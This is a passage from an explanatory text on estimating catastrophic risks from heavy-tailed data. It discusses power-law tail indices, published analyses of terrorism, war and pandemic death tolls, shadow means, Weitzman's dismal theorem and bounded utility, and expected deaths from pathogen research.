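The simplest heavy-tailed model is the Pareto distribution, or power law, which is the generalised Pareto with $\sigma = \xi u$. Above the threshold $K$,

$$S(x) = S(K)\left(\frac{K}{x}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

With an index of 2, a loss ten times larger is 100 times rarer, but with an index of 1 it is only ten times rarer. In that case, the area under the curve between 1,000 and 10,000 deaths equals the area between 10,000 and 100,000, and so on without end, so the mean is infinite. For indices above 1, the tail contribution is

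$$\int_K^\infty S(K)\left(\frac{K}{x}\right)^{\alpha}dx = \frac{S(K)\,K}{\alpha-1}.$$

Dividing by $S(K)$ gives the average amount by which a catastrophe exceeds $K$. Adding $K$ gives the mean loss in a catastrophe:

$$E(X \mid X>K) = K+\frac{K}{\alpha-1} = K\,\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}.$$

| Tail index | Mean deaths in an incident above 1,000 | Chance that such an incident exceeds 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
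| 2 | 2,000 | 1.0% |
| 1.5 | 3,000 | 3.2% |
| 1.1 | 11,000 | 7.9% |
| 1.05 | 21,000 | 8.9% |

Lowering the index from 1.1 to 1.05 nearly doubles the mean but raises the chance of exceeding 10,000 deaths by only one percentage point. The mean is most sensitive to the index where different values of the index are hardest to tell apart in data.

### The Hill estimator

Under a power law, the logarithm of $X/u$ follows an exponential distribution, because

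$$P\left(\ln\frac{X}{u}>t\right) = P(X>ue^t) = e^{-\alpha t}.$$

Its mean is $1/\alpha$. The Hill estimator averages the logarithms of the $k$ losses above the threshold and takes the reciprocal:

$$\frac{1}{\hat\alpha} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{X_i}{u}.$$

Analysts often use one of the recorded losses as the threshold, plot the estimate for many values of $k$, and look for a range where the estimate stays level.

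Suppose the 20 logarithms in our record average 0.833, which gives an index of 1.2. With that index, there is a 27% chance that none of the 20 incidents exceeds 1,000 deaths, so the estimate is compatible with the rest of the record. The standard error is about $\hat\alpha/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.27, which gives a rough 95% interval of 0.67 to 1.73. An exact calculation for a perfect power law gives 0.73 to 1.78. Both intervals include values at which the mean is infinite.

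| | Index 0.67 | Index 1.2 | Index 1.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an incident exceeds 1,000 deaths | 2.1% | 0.63% | 0.19% |
| Chance that an incident exceeds 100,000 deaths | 1 in 1,050 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 1.5 million |
| Area under the curve beyond 100 deaths, no cap | infinite | 50 deaths | 14 deaths |
| The same area with a cap of 8 billion | 11,500 deaths | 49 deaths | 14 deaths |

The chance of passing ten times the threshold varies about elevenfold over the interval, and the chance of passing a thousand times the threshold varies about 1,400-fold. Extrapolated probabilities are therefore also very uncertain, although they cannot exceed 1. The model is not needed at 1,000 deaths, because a simple count limits the probability to 1.487%, which is less than the 2.1% the model gives for an index of 0.67.

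The last row counts any loss above 8 billion as 8 billion. For a power law with a cap $M$, the area beyond $u$ is

$$S(u)\,u\,\frac{(M/u)^{1-\alpha}-1}{1-\alpha}.$$

Combining a cap with a power law reduces the upper limit on the tail's contribution from 119 million deaths per incident, with the cap alone, to 11,500. But this reduction assumes that a slope estimated from losses between 100 and 1,000 deaths holds up to 8 billion. Without a cap, averaging over the uncertain index does not help, because any probability that the index is 1 or less makes the average infinite.

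The interval would exclude 1 only if the record contained at least about 140 exceedances for an estimate of 1.2, or about 1,700 for an estimate of 1.05. A single event can also move the estimate below 1. One more incident that killed a million people would add 9.2 to the sum of logarithms and lower the estimate from 1.2 to 0.81.

### Attacks the size of 11 September 2001

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked whether the attack on New York was a statistical outlier. They used a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007 and removed the New York attack, which killed 2,749 people. The largest remaining attack, a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500.

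They then drew 10,000 random resamples of the attacks, fitted a tail to each, and calculated the chance that at least one attack in the period would kill 2,749 people or more. This bootstrap accounts for uncertainty in the tail's parameters. To account for uncertainty about its shape, they also tried two distributions that eventually fall faster than any power law. In three of the four versions they fixed the threshold at 10 deaths, and in the other an algorithm chose it for each resample.

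| Tail model | Chance per attack | Chance over 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold of 10 deaths | 2.7 in 100,000 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, threshold estimated | 3.5 in 100,000 | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 1.6 in 100,000 | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 0.9 in 100,000 | 11% | 6–17% |

Statistical tests did not show which model fitted best. Clauset and Woodard concluded that an attack as large as the one in New York was not an outlier, because even the lowest estimate of its probability was far from negligible. With that attack back in the data, they forecast the chance of another one that size from 2012 to 2021. The forecast depended more on the future number of attacks than on the choice of tail model. The chance was 4 to 12% with 400 deadly attacks a year worldwide, 19 to 46% with 2,000, and 64 to 94% with 10,000.

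Clauset and Woodard's power-law exponent of 2.4 describes the density, which falls one power faster than the exceedance curve. The tail index is therefore 1.4, and the mean for attacks with at least 10 deaths is 35 deaths. This finite mean is much less reliable than the estimated probabilities. For international attacks, which are 12% of the total, Clauset and Woodard estimate a density exponent of 1.93, or a tail index of 0.93. A mixture of distributions eventually falls as slowly as its heaviest component, so if both fits were literally true, the mean would be infinite for international attacks and hence for all attacks. The estimated chance of an attack on the scale of New York changes much less, from 35% using all attacks to 48% using international attacks alone.

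Several statisticians commented on the paper in the same journal, under the title *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. Reich and Porter (2013) fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, which has one more parameter than the power law, and varied the threshold.

| Threshold (deaths) | Attacks above it | Shape $\xi$ | Chance of an attack like New York | 90% interval |
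|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 853 | 0.56 | 8.9% | 3–18% |
| 50 | 102 | 0.34 | 1% | 0–7% |
| 100 | 33 | −0.03 | about 0 | 0–0.2% |

A low threshold can bias the estimate by including attacks that may not follow the same curve as the largest ones, while a high threshold leaves too few attacks for a precise estimate. Reich and Porter compare the problem to rainfall in the southern United States, where most storms are thunderstorms but the extremes come mostly from tropical storms. They doubt that 853 attacks were comparable to the one on New York, and their diagnostic plots suggest that a threshold of 10 deaths is too low for the generalised Pareto model.

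Clauset and Woodard answered in their *Rejoinder* (2013) that raising the threshold also shrinks the sample, which makes a flexible model more likely to overfit. They preferred the power law because it has fewer parameters and because it was the only tail model for terrorism for which researchers had proposed generating mechanisms. Reich and Porter themselves found the power-law results much less sensitive to the threshold.

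That stability is partly a result of the power law having only one parameter, which leaves the curve little room to change. But the estimate of almost zero is not reassuring either, because the attack did happen. If the fit to the 33 largest other attacks is right, the attack on New York came from a process not represented in those attacks, and the curve fitted to them gives no information about the next such attack.

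Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested Clauset and Woodard's 90% intervals on simulated data. They generated sets of 1,000 attacks from known tails and counted how often the intervals contained the true chance of a catastrophe. Coverage was close to 90% or above in four of six set-ups, but only 64% and 71% in the other two. In one of those two, the data came from a generalised Pareto distribution and the algorithm had to find the threshold. It tended to set the threshold too low and estimate too heavy a tail. Analysts working with real data don't know which set-up they are in, so they cannot rely on the stated 90%.

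### Wars and the shadow mean

The estimated tail index for wars is so low that we have to ask whether losses have a cap. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, compiled 565 conflicts from the years 1 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 casualties. They rescaled each toll to a world population of 7.2 billion, so a war that killed 1% of the people then alive counts as 72 million deaths. For conflicts above 145,000 rescaled deaths, they estimated a shape $\xi$ of 1.59 with a standard error of 0.13. This gives a tail index of 0.63, and its 95% interval, about 0.54 to 0.74, is entirely below 1.

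Taken literally, the model has an infinite mean, which the cap on deaths rules out. Cirillo and Taleb therefore transform the data before fitting. With a lower threshold $L$ and a cap $M$, a loss $y$ becomes

$$\varphi(y) = L - M\ln\frac{M-y}{M-L}.$$

This transformation hardly changes losses far below the cap. The 73 million deaths of the Second World War, without rescaling, become 73.4 million. A loss of half the world's population, 3.6 billion, becomes 5 billion, a loss of 99% becomes 33 billion, and a loss of the whole population becomes infinite. The transformed losses have no upper limit, so a heavy-tailed generalised Pareto distribution can describe them. Reversing the transformation gives a distribution of actual deaths that ends at $M$ and has a finite mean.

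Cirillo and Taleb call this the shadow mean because it includes losses that are possible under the model but have not yet occurred. They report a shadow mean of 36.9 million rescaled deaths for conflicts above the threshold, about twice the sample mean of 17.7 million. Entering their published parameters in their formula gives a lower figure, about 30 million, which is still 1.7 times the sample mean.

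Raising the cap by a quarter, to 9 billion, raises the reported shadow mean by only 9%, whereas the cap-based bound on the tail contribution rises in proportion to the cap.

The historical tolls are often guesses. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 to 36 million deaths. Historians also combine separate campaigns under one name, such as the Mongol invasions, and Cirillo and Taleb see no principled way to decide how long a single war may last. To address these doubts, they removed up to 10% of the largest conflicts at random 100,000 times, and $\xi$ stayed above 1 in more than 99% of cases. In another 100,000 resamples of the data, it fell to 1 or less in under 0.5%. The finding that $\xi$ exceeds 1 therefore does not depend on a few doubtful entries. These tests cannot show, however, whether the curve keeps its shape beyond the largest recorded war.

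### Pandemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied the same method to 72 epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. Only 25 of them exceeded the fitting threshold of 200,000 deaths. The estimated $\xi$ is 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, so the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 2.6. It therefore includes values below 1, for which the mean is finite even without a cap.

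They report a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, compared with a sample mean of 13.9 million. The shadow mean appears to be too low, because it matches their formula only with a scale parameter that describes all 72 epidemics. With the scale they fitted to the 25 largest, the formula gives about 57 million. Nearly 90% of that mean comes from pandemics deadlier than the Black Death, the largest in the data at an estimated 137.5 million deaths, so most of the expected loss is extrapolated from the slope of the historical record.

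The uncertainty in the slope therefore makes the mean uncertain too. If we keep the scale and the cap fixed and move $\xi$ from one end of its interval to the other, the shadow mean ranges from 3 million to 275 million deaths.

Cirillo and Taleb tested their result by changing every death toll at random by up to 20%. In all 10,000 altered copies, $\xi$ was above 1, with a standard deviation of 0.10. This test covers errors in the recorded tolls but not the larger uncertainty that arises because history could have produced a different set of pandemics. In a footnote, they concede that more data could make the mean finite, but they argue that the sample average would still be unreliable because the variance would remain infinite.

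Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, objected that the data do not establish a power law. A log-normal distribution, under which the logarithm of the loss is normal, has a finite mean and fits all 72 epidemics well. The power law fits about as well only for the 21 largest, those above about 350,000 deaths. With smaller epidemics included, the log-normal fits significantly better. The fitted tail index also keeps rising with the threshold, starting from 0.34 at 33,000 deaths, whereas under a power law it should level off.

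Corral then simulated 72 epidemics from the fitted log-normal and repeated Cirillo and Taleb's checks. One check tracks the ratio of the largest loss to the sum of all losses as data accumulate. If the mean is finite, this ratio eventually falls to zero. It does not do so in the historical data, which Cirillo and Taleb take as a sign of an infinite mean. But the ratio does not fall to zero in the simulated data either, even though their true mean is finite, because 72 observations are too few.

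This disagreement affects the expected loss less than it seems to. Corral's fitted distribution has a mean of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, but more than half of that comes from epidemics that would kill more people than the world contains. Counting each of those as 7.7 billion deaths, the world population in 2020, lowers the mean to about 14 million. Cirillo and Taleb's model, with the corrected scale, gives a mean of about 20 million for all epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths. Both models need the population cap, and with it they put the expected loss at roughly three to four times the sample average of 4.9 million.

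### Bank losses

Banks face the same difficulty with operational losses, such as those from fraud, mistakes and computer failures. Cirillo and Taleb take the notion of an infinite-mean phenomenon from a 2006 paper on these losses, *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk*, by Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin. The LDA, or loss distribution approach, models the frequency and severity of losses separately. If the severity model has a tail index of 1 or less, the expected yearly total is infinite however few losses the bank has.

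One remedy is the shadow mean, to which *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) devotes a chapter. A bank's loss, for example, is capped at what the bank is worth. Suppose that losses above 1 million dollars have a tail index of 0.9. Their mean is about 16 million dollars if the cap is 10 billion and about 23 million if it is 100 billion, so a tenfold error in the cap changes the mean by only about 40%.

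### Extinction estimates from conflict deaths

The choice of model has an even larger effect at the far end of the curve. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates the annual probability that a conflict kills everyone. It starts from the share of the world's population that died in conflicts each year from 1400 to 2000. About 1% died in the worst year, so estimating the probability of extinction requires extending the curve to a loss 100 times as large.

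The author fitted 111 types of distribution to the deadliest 10% of years, then fitted Pareto distributions to smaller and smaller groups of the deadliest years.

| Fitted model | Annual probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| 111 types of distribution, 95th percentile | 1 in 20 |
| 111 types of distribution, mean | 1 in 170 |
| 111 types of distribution, median | 0 |
| Generalised Pareto, deadliest 10% of years | 1 in 2,900 |
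| Pareto, deadliest 48% of years | about 1 in 8,000 |
| Pareto, years with tolls above about 0.1% of the population | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Pareto, deadliest 32 years | 1 in 110 billion |

The author rejects the highest estimate, 1 in 20 a year, because humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving the 601 years at that rate. No such check can distinguish between the estimates of 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 110 billion. Measures of fit did not help much either. The generalised Pareto scored slightly better than the Pareto on one standard measure, although the author judged from the graph that it fitted much worse.

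The post's conclusion that the risk is astronomically low relies on the 32 deadliest years, which the author considers the most informative about extinction and a large enough sample. These years are not 32 independent observations. The highest tolls fall in the first half of the 17th century, during the Thirty Years' War, and successive years of one war share the same causes, so the sample may contain little more than a single war.

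Those tolls also depend on a correction for missing records. On the advice of the historian who compiled the data, the author assumes that the catalogue contains 4% of conflict deaths in 1400, 10% in 1700 and all of them in 2000. The correction multiplies the deaths of the Thirty Years' War by 11 or 12. The historian described his figures as "not much better than a wild-assed guess". Without the correction, the deadliest years would be those of the two world wars.

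### Outliers and changing processes

A curve fitted to ordinary catastrophes won't account for events that arise in a different way. Some researchers call such outliers dragon kings. On the exceedance curve, they appear as a flat stretch beyond the point where the fitted power law gives a very small probability. The paper containing the extinction estimate acknowledges this possibility but replies that the unseen part of the curve could just as well be steeper.

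The two possibilities do not balance because, as Ord and colleagues argue, a very small estimate can rise by far more than it can fall. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the curve flattens and the true probability is 1 in 100,000, this alone adds 1 in 100 million to the overall probability, about 1,000 times the original estimate.

The tail may also be lighter than a power law. Schoenberg (2013), in another comment on the terrorism paper, points out that a tapered Pareto distribution fits some records of earthquakes and wildfires better. This distribution follows a power law at first and then falls exponentially, so the two curves can be almost identical over the range where most of the data lie. With such a tail, the attack on New York might be an outlier after all.

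Schoenberg also questions whether attacks are independent draws from one distribution. Earthquakes come in clusters of aftershocks, and terrorist attacks probably cluster too, though less strongly. Attack sizes can follow a Pareto curve whether or not the attacks are independent, so a good fit isn't evidence of independence. In Clauset and Woodard's data, the number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Clauset and Woodard reply that the mix of sizes changed little, with the share of attacks killing at least 10 people averaging about 8%. They accept that the process is unlikely to stay stable in the long term.

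Cirillo and Taleb find no trend in the frequency of large wars since 1500, contrary to the psychologist Steven Pinker's argument that violence has declined. Wars with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average, so a gap of at least 60 years would occur about half the time even if nothing had changed. A real decline would be hard to detect for the same reason, and Cirillo and Taleb accept that the data neither support nor refute one. They also warn that modern weapons and connections between countries could now spread a war to the whole world, which was impossible in antiquity. If so, the tail index is estimated partly from ancient wars, which came from a process that has since changed.

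One defense of the extinction estimate is that weapons improved throughout the period from 1400 to 2000 and the curve still fell steeply. But nuclear weapons existed for only the last 55 years of that record. By the rule of three, 55 years without a nuclear war put an upper limit of about 5.5% on its annual probability, and a curve fitted to conflicts without large-scale nuclear use cannot predict how many people such a war would kill.

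## Can prior beliefs supply what the incident record lacks?

Suppose a safety measure would halve the loss from every incident, at a cost equivalent to 10 deaths per incident. The measure is worth adopting only if the expected loss per incident is above 20 deaths. Anyone who adopts or rejects it therefore acts on some belief about the expected loss, whether or not the incident record can supply one.

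Bayesian statistics turns that belief into a calculation. Before seeing the data, the analyst assigns a probability to each possible loss distribution. These probabilities are the prior. The analyst then multiplies each one by the probability of the data under that distribution and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior. Averaging the expected loss over the posterior gives a single number that can be used directly in the decision.

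Leonard Savage, who proved the impossibility theorem with Bahadur, was also a founder of this approach. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he showed that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility under some set of personal probabilities. The two results are compatible because the impossibility theorem concerns methods that must work for each distribution separately, whereas a Bayesian estimate has to be right only on average over the distributions in the prior. A prior can also include knowledge that the record lacks, such as engineering calculations or accidents in similar industries.

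### Priors for the exceedance probability

The usual priors for an exceedance probability $p$ have a density proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. After $x$ catastrophes in $n$ incidents, the posterior mean is

$$\frac{a+x}{a+b+n}.$$

The uniform prior, with $a=b=1$, treats all values of $p$ as equally likely. For no catastrophes in 200 incidents, it gives 1/202, or about 0.5%. The Jeffreys prior, with $a=b=\tfrac12$, comes from a rule that gives equivalent results whether we work with $p$ or a transformation of it, such as the odds. For the same record, this prior gives 0.5/201, or about 0.25%.

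The two posterior means differ by a factor of two, which is modest for a record with no catastrophes. With one catastrophe, they would be closer, at 0.99% under the uniform prior and 0.75% under the Jeffreys prior. For the existing record, the uniform prior gives a 95% posterior probability that $p$ lies below 1.48%, nearly the same limit as the Clopper–Pearson bound of 1.487%. The Jeffreys prior gives a limit of about 0.95%.

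The two priors agree this well because both are vague. An engineer whose prior has $a=1$ and $b=9{,}999$ starts from a probability of 1 in 10,000 and ends at 1 in 10,200. That prior carries as much weight as 10,000 incidents, so another 200 barely change the estimate.

### The severity of a catastrophe

As the first section showed, the probability of a record with no catastrophes does not depend on how many people a catastrophe would kill. So if the prior treats severity as independent of $p$ and of the distribution of smaller losses, the posterior for severity is the same as the prior. The expected tail contribution is then the posterior mean of $p$ times the prior mean of the excess above 1,000 deaths.

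Under the uniform prior for $p$, an analyst who expects a catastrophe to kill 2,000 people, as in the mild version of the earlier example, gets a tail contribution of 5 deaths per incident. An analyst who expects 2,999,000 deaths, as in the severe version, gets 14,800. The incident record does not narrow their disagreement, which remains a factor of 2,998. A third analyst who gives the severe version a 1% probability gets about 150 deaths per incident, nearly all from the severe version.

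A prior can link severity to things the record does measure, such as frequency, and a record without catastrophes can then raise the expected loss. Suppose an analyst considers two possibilities equally likely: catastrophes have a probability of 1% per incident and kill 2,000 people, or they have a probability of 0.1% per incident and kill 2 million. The expected tail contribution is about 1,000 deaths per incident. A record of 200 incidents without a catastrophe is about six times as probable under the second possibility, so the probability of that possibility rises from 50% to 86%. The expected tail contribution therefore rises to about 1,700 deaths per incident.

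### An infinite average of finite means

A power law links severity to smaller losses through its tail index $\alpha$. As the last section showed, the mean loss in a catastrophe is $K\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ when $\alpha$ exceeds 1. Suppose the analyst is certain that it does, so that every candidate model has a finite mean. If the posterior density $\pi(\alpha)$ is at least some positive number $c$ between 1 and $1+d$, then

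$$\int_1^{1+d} \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\,\pi(\alpha)\,d\alpha \;\ge\; c\int_1^{1+d}\frac{d\alpha}{\alpha-1} = \infty.$$

The expected loss averaged over the posterior is infinite, even though every model in it has a finite expected loss. More data cannot fix this, because a finite record never reduces a positive density to zero.

The average diverges slowly, though. With $\alpha$ spread evenly between 1.1 and 2, the average catastrophe kills about 3,560 people. Starting the range at 1.001 raises this to 7,900, and starting it at 1.000001 raises it to 14,800. If deaths are capped at 8 billion, the average is finite even when the range starts at exactly 1. It is then about 4,340 deaths, and a cap ten times higher raises it by only 3%.

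The cap matters far more if $\alpha$ could be below 1. With a prior that spreads $\alpha$ evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, the average is about 420,000 deaths under the cap of 8 billion and 1.1 million under the higher cap. An analyst with a prior like the first can ignore the infinity once there is any reasonable cap, but under a prior like the second, the answer again depends on the cap.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

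Even when physical losses are capped, their expected value can be infinite if the value placed on them grows without limit as they approach the cap. The economist Weitzman (2009) derived an infinite expected value of this kind in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. He compares consumption today with consumption in about two centuries. Let $C$ be future consumption, after climate damage, as a fraction of today's. The loss of consumption is capped because $C$ cannot fall below zero.

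Weitzman uses a standard utility function, under which an extra unit of consumption is worth $C^{-\eta}$ to someone who consumes $C$. The exponent $\eta$ measures aversion to risk, and he considers 2 a plausible value. With $\eta = 2$, an extra unit is worth four times as much to people with half of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people with 1% of it. The amount of present consumption that society should give up for one certain extra unit in the future is proportional to the expected value of $C^{-\eta}$.

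If the logarithm of consumption, $Y=\ln C$, is normal with a known mean $\mu$ and a known standard deviation $s$, this expected value is finite:

$$E(C^{-\eta}) = \exp\left(-\eta\mu+\tfrac12\eta^2s^2\right).$$

In reality we have to estimate $s$. Weitzman supposes that the analyst has $n$ observations and a prior for $s$ proportional to $s^{-k}$, a form that does not depend on the unit of measurement. Averaging the normal distribution over the posterior for $s$ produces a Student's t distribution, whose density $f(y)$ falls in the tails only as the power $|y|^{-(n+k)}$. The expected value becomes

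$$E(C^{-\eta}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\eta y} f(y)\,dy = \infty,$$

because $e^{-\eta y}$ grows faster than any power of $|y|$ shrinks as $y$ falls. More observations thin the tail, but no finite number is enough. The result does not depend on the normal distribution. An unknown scale has the same effect on almost any distribution of $Y$, including one that would rule out extreme losses if its scale were known.

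How much this matters in practice depends on how far consumption must fall before the integrand starts to grow. With $\eta=2$, $k=1$ and moderate variation in the data, the integrand shrinks until consumption has fallen to about $e^{-(n+1)/2}$ of today's level, and then grows. That level is 0.4% of today's consumption for ten observations and about $10^{-44}$ of it for 200, which is far less than a cent for the whole world and too little to keep anyone alive.

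Weitzman does not take the infinity literally either. He sets a floor $D$ on consumption, below which people die, and derives it from the value of a statistical life. This is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the reduction. If 100,000 people each pay 100 dollars to lower their own risk by 1 in 100,000, they value one statistical life at 10 million dollars. With $\eta=2$ and a life worth $v$ times yearly consumption, the floor is

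$$D = \frac{1}{1+v}.$$

Estimates for individuals put $v$ at around 100, so $D$ is about 1% of today's consumption. Weitzman thinks $v$ must be much higher for a catastrophe that could end civilisation, though he doesn't know how much higher. If $v$ is 1,000, the floor $D$ drops to 0.1% and the highest possible value of an extra unit of consumption rises from about 10,000 to about a million.

Weitzman's "dismal theorem" states that for any $n$ and $k$, the expected value grows without limit as $v$ grows. But for a fixed $v$, it approaches its true value as observations accumulate. This is the same gap between pointwise and uniform guarantees that undermined the t-interval. A prior that falls faster than any power of $s$ keeps the expected value finite for every $v$, but Weitzman notes that the answer then depends on the prior's exact form.

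### Bounded utility

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) objects to Weitzman's utility function. Zero consumption usually means death, so an extra unit of consumption near zero should be worth a great deal, but not infinitely much. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) considers an asteroid that could wipe out all consumption and would cost 10 trillion dollars to deflect. Under Weitzman's utility function, society should pay to deflect it even if the probability of a strike were 1 in $10^{20}$.

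Pindyck uses a deliberately simple model in which warming of $T$ degrees reduces consumption to $1/(1+T)$ of its normal level. He compares an exponential distribution for $T$ with a power law with a tail index of 4/3. Both give about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5 degrees. He assumes that the value of an extra unit of consumption stops rising once consumption falls to some low level. The table applies his formulas with $\eta=2$ and several values of that level.

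| Consumption level at which the value stops rising | Expected value, exponential | Expected value, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 11% of normal | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| 9% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 5% | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 1% | 13.0 | 63.1 |
| No limit | 13 | infinite |

Any limit makes the result finite. With a limit at 11%, the exponential distribution gives the higher value because it assigns more probability to moderately severe warming. Pindyck therefore concludes that a heavy tail does not by itself justify spending more on prevention.

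Weitzman anticipated part of this in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He accepts that the infinity is easy to remove, but argues that the remaining finite number depends on obscure details of how the infinity is removed. The table supports him too, since moving the limit from 9% to 1% of normal consumption changes the exponential result by 3% but multiplies the power-law result by five. The limit is the level below which an extra unit of consumption stops gaining value. Setting it requires a judgement about people close to starvation, which climate data cannot settle.

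The same reasoning applies to deaths. Suppose we count $x$ deaths as a disutility of $B(1-e^{-x/B})$, with $B$ equal to a million. Small losses count almost in full, a million deaths count as 632,000, and no loss can count as more than a million. The running record then limits the expected disutility from catastrophes to 1.487% of a million, or about 14,900, without any physical cap, because the bound $B$ replaces the cap $M$. But the death of the entire world population counts only 1.6 times as much as a million deaths, and people who reject that ratio will reject the estimate.

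Bounded utility also has theoretical support. Peter Fishburn proved that Savage's consistency conditions together require utility to be bounded, so an analyst who cites Savage to justify using an expectation cannot consistently use an unbounded utility function.

### How heavy is the tail of consumption?

Nordhaus's other objection is that the theorem needs a very heavy tail. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he concluded that its conditions do not hold in a wide range of uncertain situations. His 2010 paper illustrates this with a consumption density proportional to $c^k$ near zero. The expected value of $c^{-\eta}$ is then finite whenever $\eta$ is less than $k+1$.

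In this example, consumption has a power-law tail, so its logarithm has an exponential tail. That is thinner than the power-law tail that Weitzman's theorem produces for the logarithm. The example shows that a heavy tail in consumption need not cause an infinite expectation, but it does not refute the theorem.

Nordhaus also looks at how far consumption has fallen in practice. From records of 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, he collects ten-year declines in output per person of at least 15% and fits a Pareto curve, which gives a parameter of 4.2. He calculates that with a parameter of 3, an infinite expectation would require an $\eta$ of at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. But his condition applies to the density, while his parameter describes the cumulative curve. The two differ by one power, so the correct minimum for $\eta$ is 3.

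For declines of more than 70%, Nordhaus's estimate drops to 2.36 with a standard error of 0.75. A 95% interval, about 0.9 to 3.8, includes Weitzman's preferred $\eta$ of 2. Nordhaus acknowledges that this standard error is too small because the ten-year periods overlap, and the most extreme declines in his data all come from Liberia. The evidence on the worst declines is therefore too sparse to exclude an infinite expectation. A country in collapse can also trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it, which would be impossible in a global collapse.

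Nordhaus proposes a physical limit too. Ice cores from Vostok in Antarctica record carbon dioxide and temperature over 400,000 years. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, a simple regression of temperature on carbon dioxide overstates the warming the gas causes, so Nordhaus treats the result as an upper limit. He suggests ruling out more than about 12 degrees of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman replies that a limit on temperature would not limit the harm. Economists choose their damage formulas to fit small temperature changes, and formulas that agree at 2 degrees can differ greatly at 10. In one well-known model, 10 degrees of warming costs 19% of output, whereas in Pindyck's it costs 91% of consumption.

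### Expected deaths from pathogen research

Biosecurity researchers face a similar calculation without a utility function. Some laboratories have altered influenza viruses to make them spread between mammals, and an escape could start a pandemic. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* judges such work by its expected benefit, following the philosopher Derek Parfit. The corresponding expected harm is the probability of a pandemic times the number of deaths it would cause.

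*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the annual probability that an accident in this kind of research in the United States would cause a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%, and the deaths from an escaped natural influenza strain at 4 to 80 million. Multiplying the two gives 80 expected deaths a year at the low end and 80,000 at the high end. The biosecurity paper assumes that deliberate misuse doubles the risk and that American laboratories do a quarter of the research, which would make the worldwide range 640 to 640,000.

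The calculation requires the mean number of deaths in a pandemic, which is higher than the typical number if severity is skewed toward large death tolls. If 4 million and 80 million deaths are the 5th and 95th percentiles of a log-normal distribution, the median is 18 million and the mean is 27 million. A heavier upper tail would widen that gap.

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has used expected-value arguments against this research. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) argue that even a moderately sized research programme would put many lives at risk under optimistic safety assumptions. In *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones* (2016), Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt argue that society usually takes more care when it can predict the number of deaths fairly well than when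 the same expected number comes from a rare disaster. Eighty deaths every year would attract attention. A 0.002% annual chance of 4 million deaths has the same expected toll, but an official who serves for ten years has a 99.98% chance of seeing none. A Future of Humanity Institute summary of the paper gives two reasons for the neglect: low probabilities are hard to estimate, and officials can have rational incentives to play them down.

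Explaining expected values to people may not be enough to change this. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* reports an experiment in which participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply a disaster's probability by its consequences, and practised on examples. The training did not change how highly they prioritised preventing human extinction.

### The mean or the median of several forecasts

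Estimates of rare catastrophes often differ by several orders of magnitude, so the result depends on how one combines them. In the last section, the 111 distributions fitted to conflict deaths gave a mean annual extinction probability of 1 in 170 and a median of zero.

If exactly one of several models is right, and model $i$ has probability $w_i$ of being that one, the overall probability of a catastrophe is

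$$P = \sum_i w_i\,p_i.$$

This is a weighted mean, so when the weights are equal, a decision based on expected losses has to use the ordinary mean, even if one model accounts for nearly all of it. The median lacks this justification because it stays the same whether the highest forecast is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2.

Supporters of the median reply that the weights should not be equal and that a mean gives too much influence to the most extreme forecast. Weighting each forecast by how likely it makes the record solves part of that problem. Suppose nine forecasters put the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in a million per incident, and a tenth puts it at 5%. The mean is 0.5%. But a 5% probability would make 200 incidents without a catastrophe almost impossible, so the reweighted mean is only 1.2 in a million. If the tenth forecaster had said 0.1%, the record would hardly count against that forecast.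 Reweighting would lower the mean only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 12,000, which is still more than 80 times the median.

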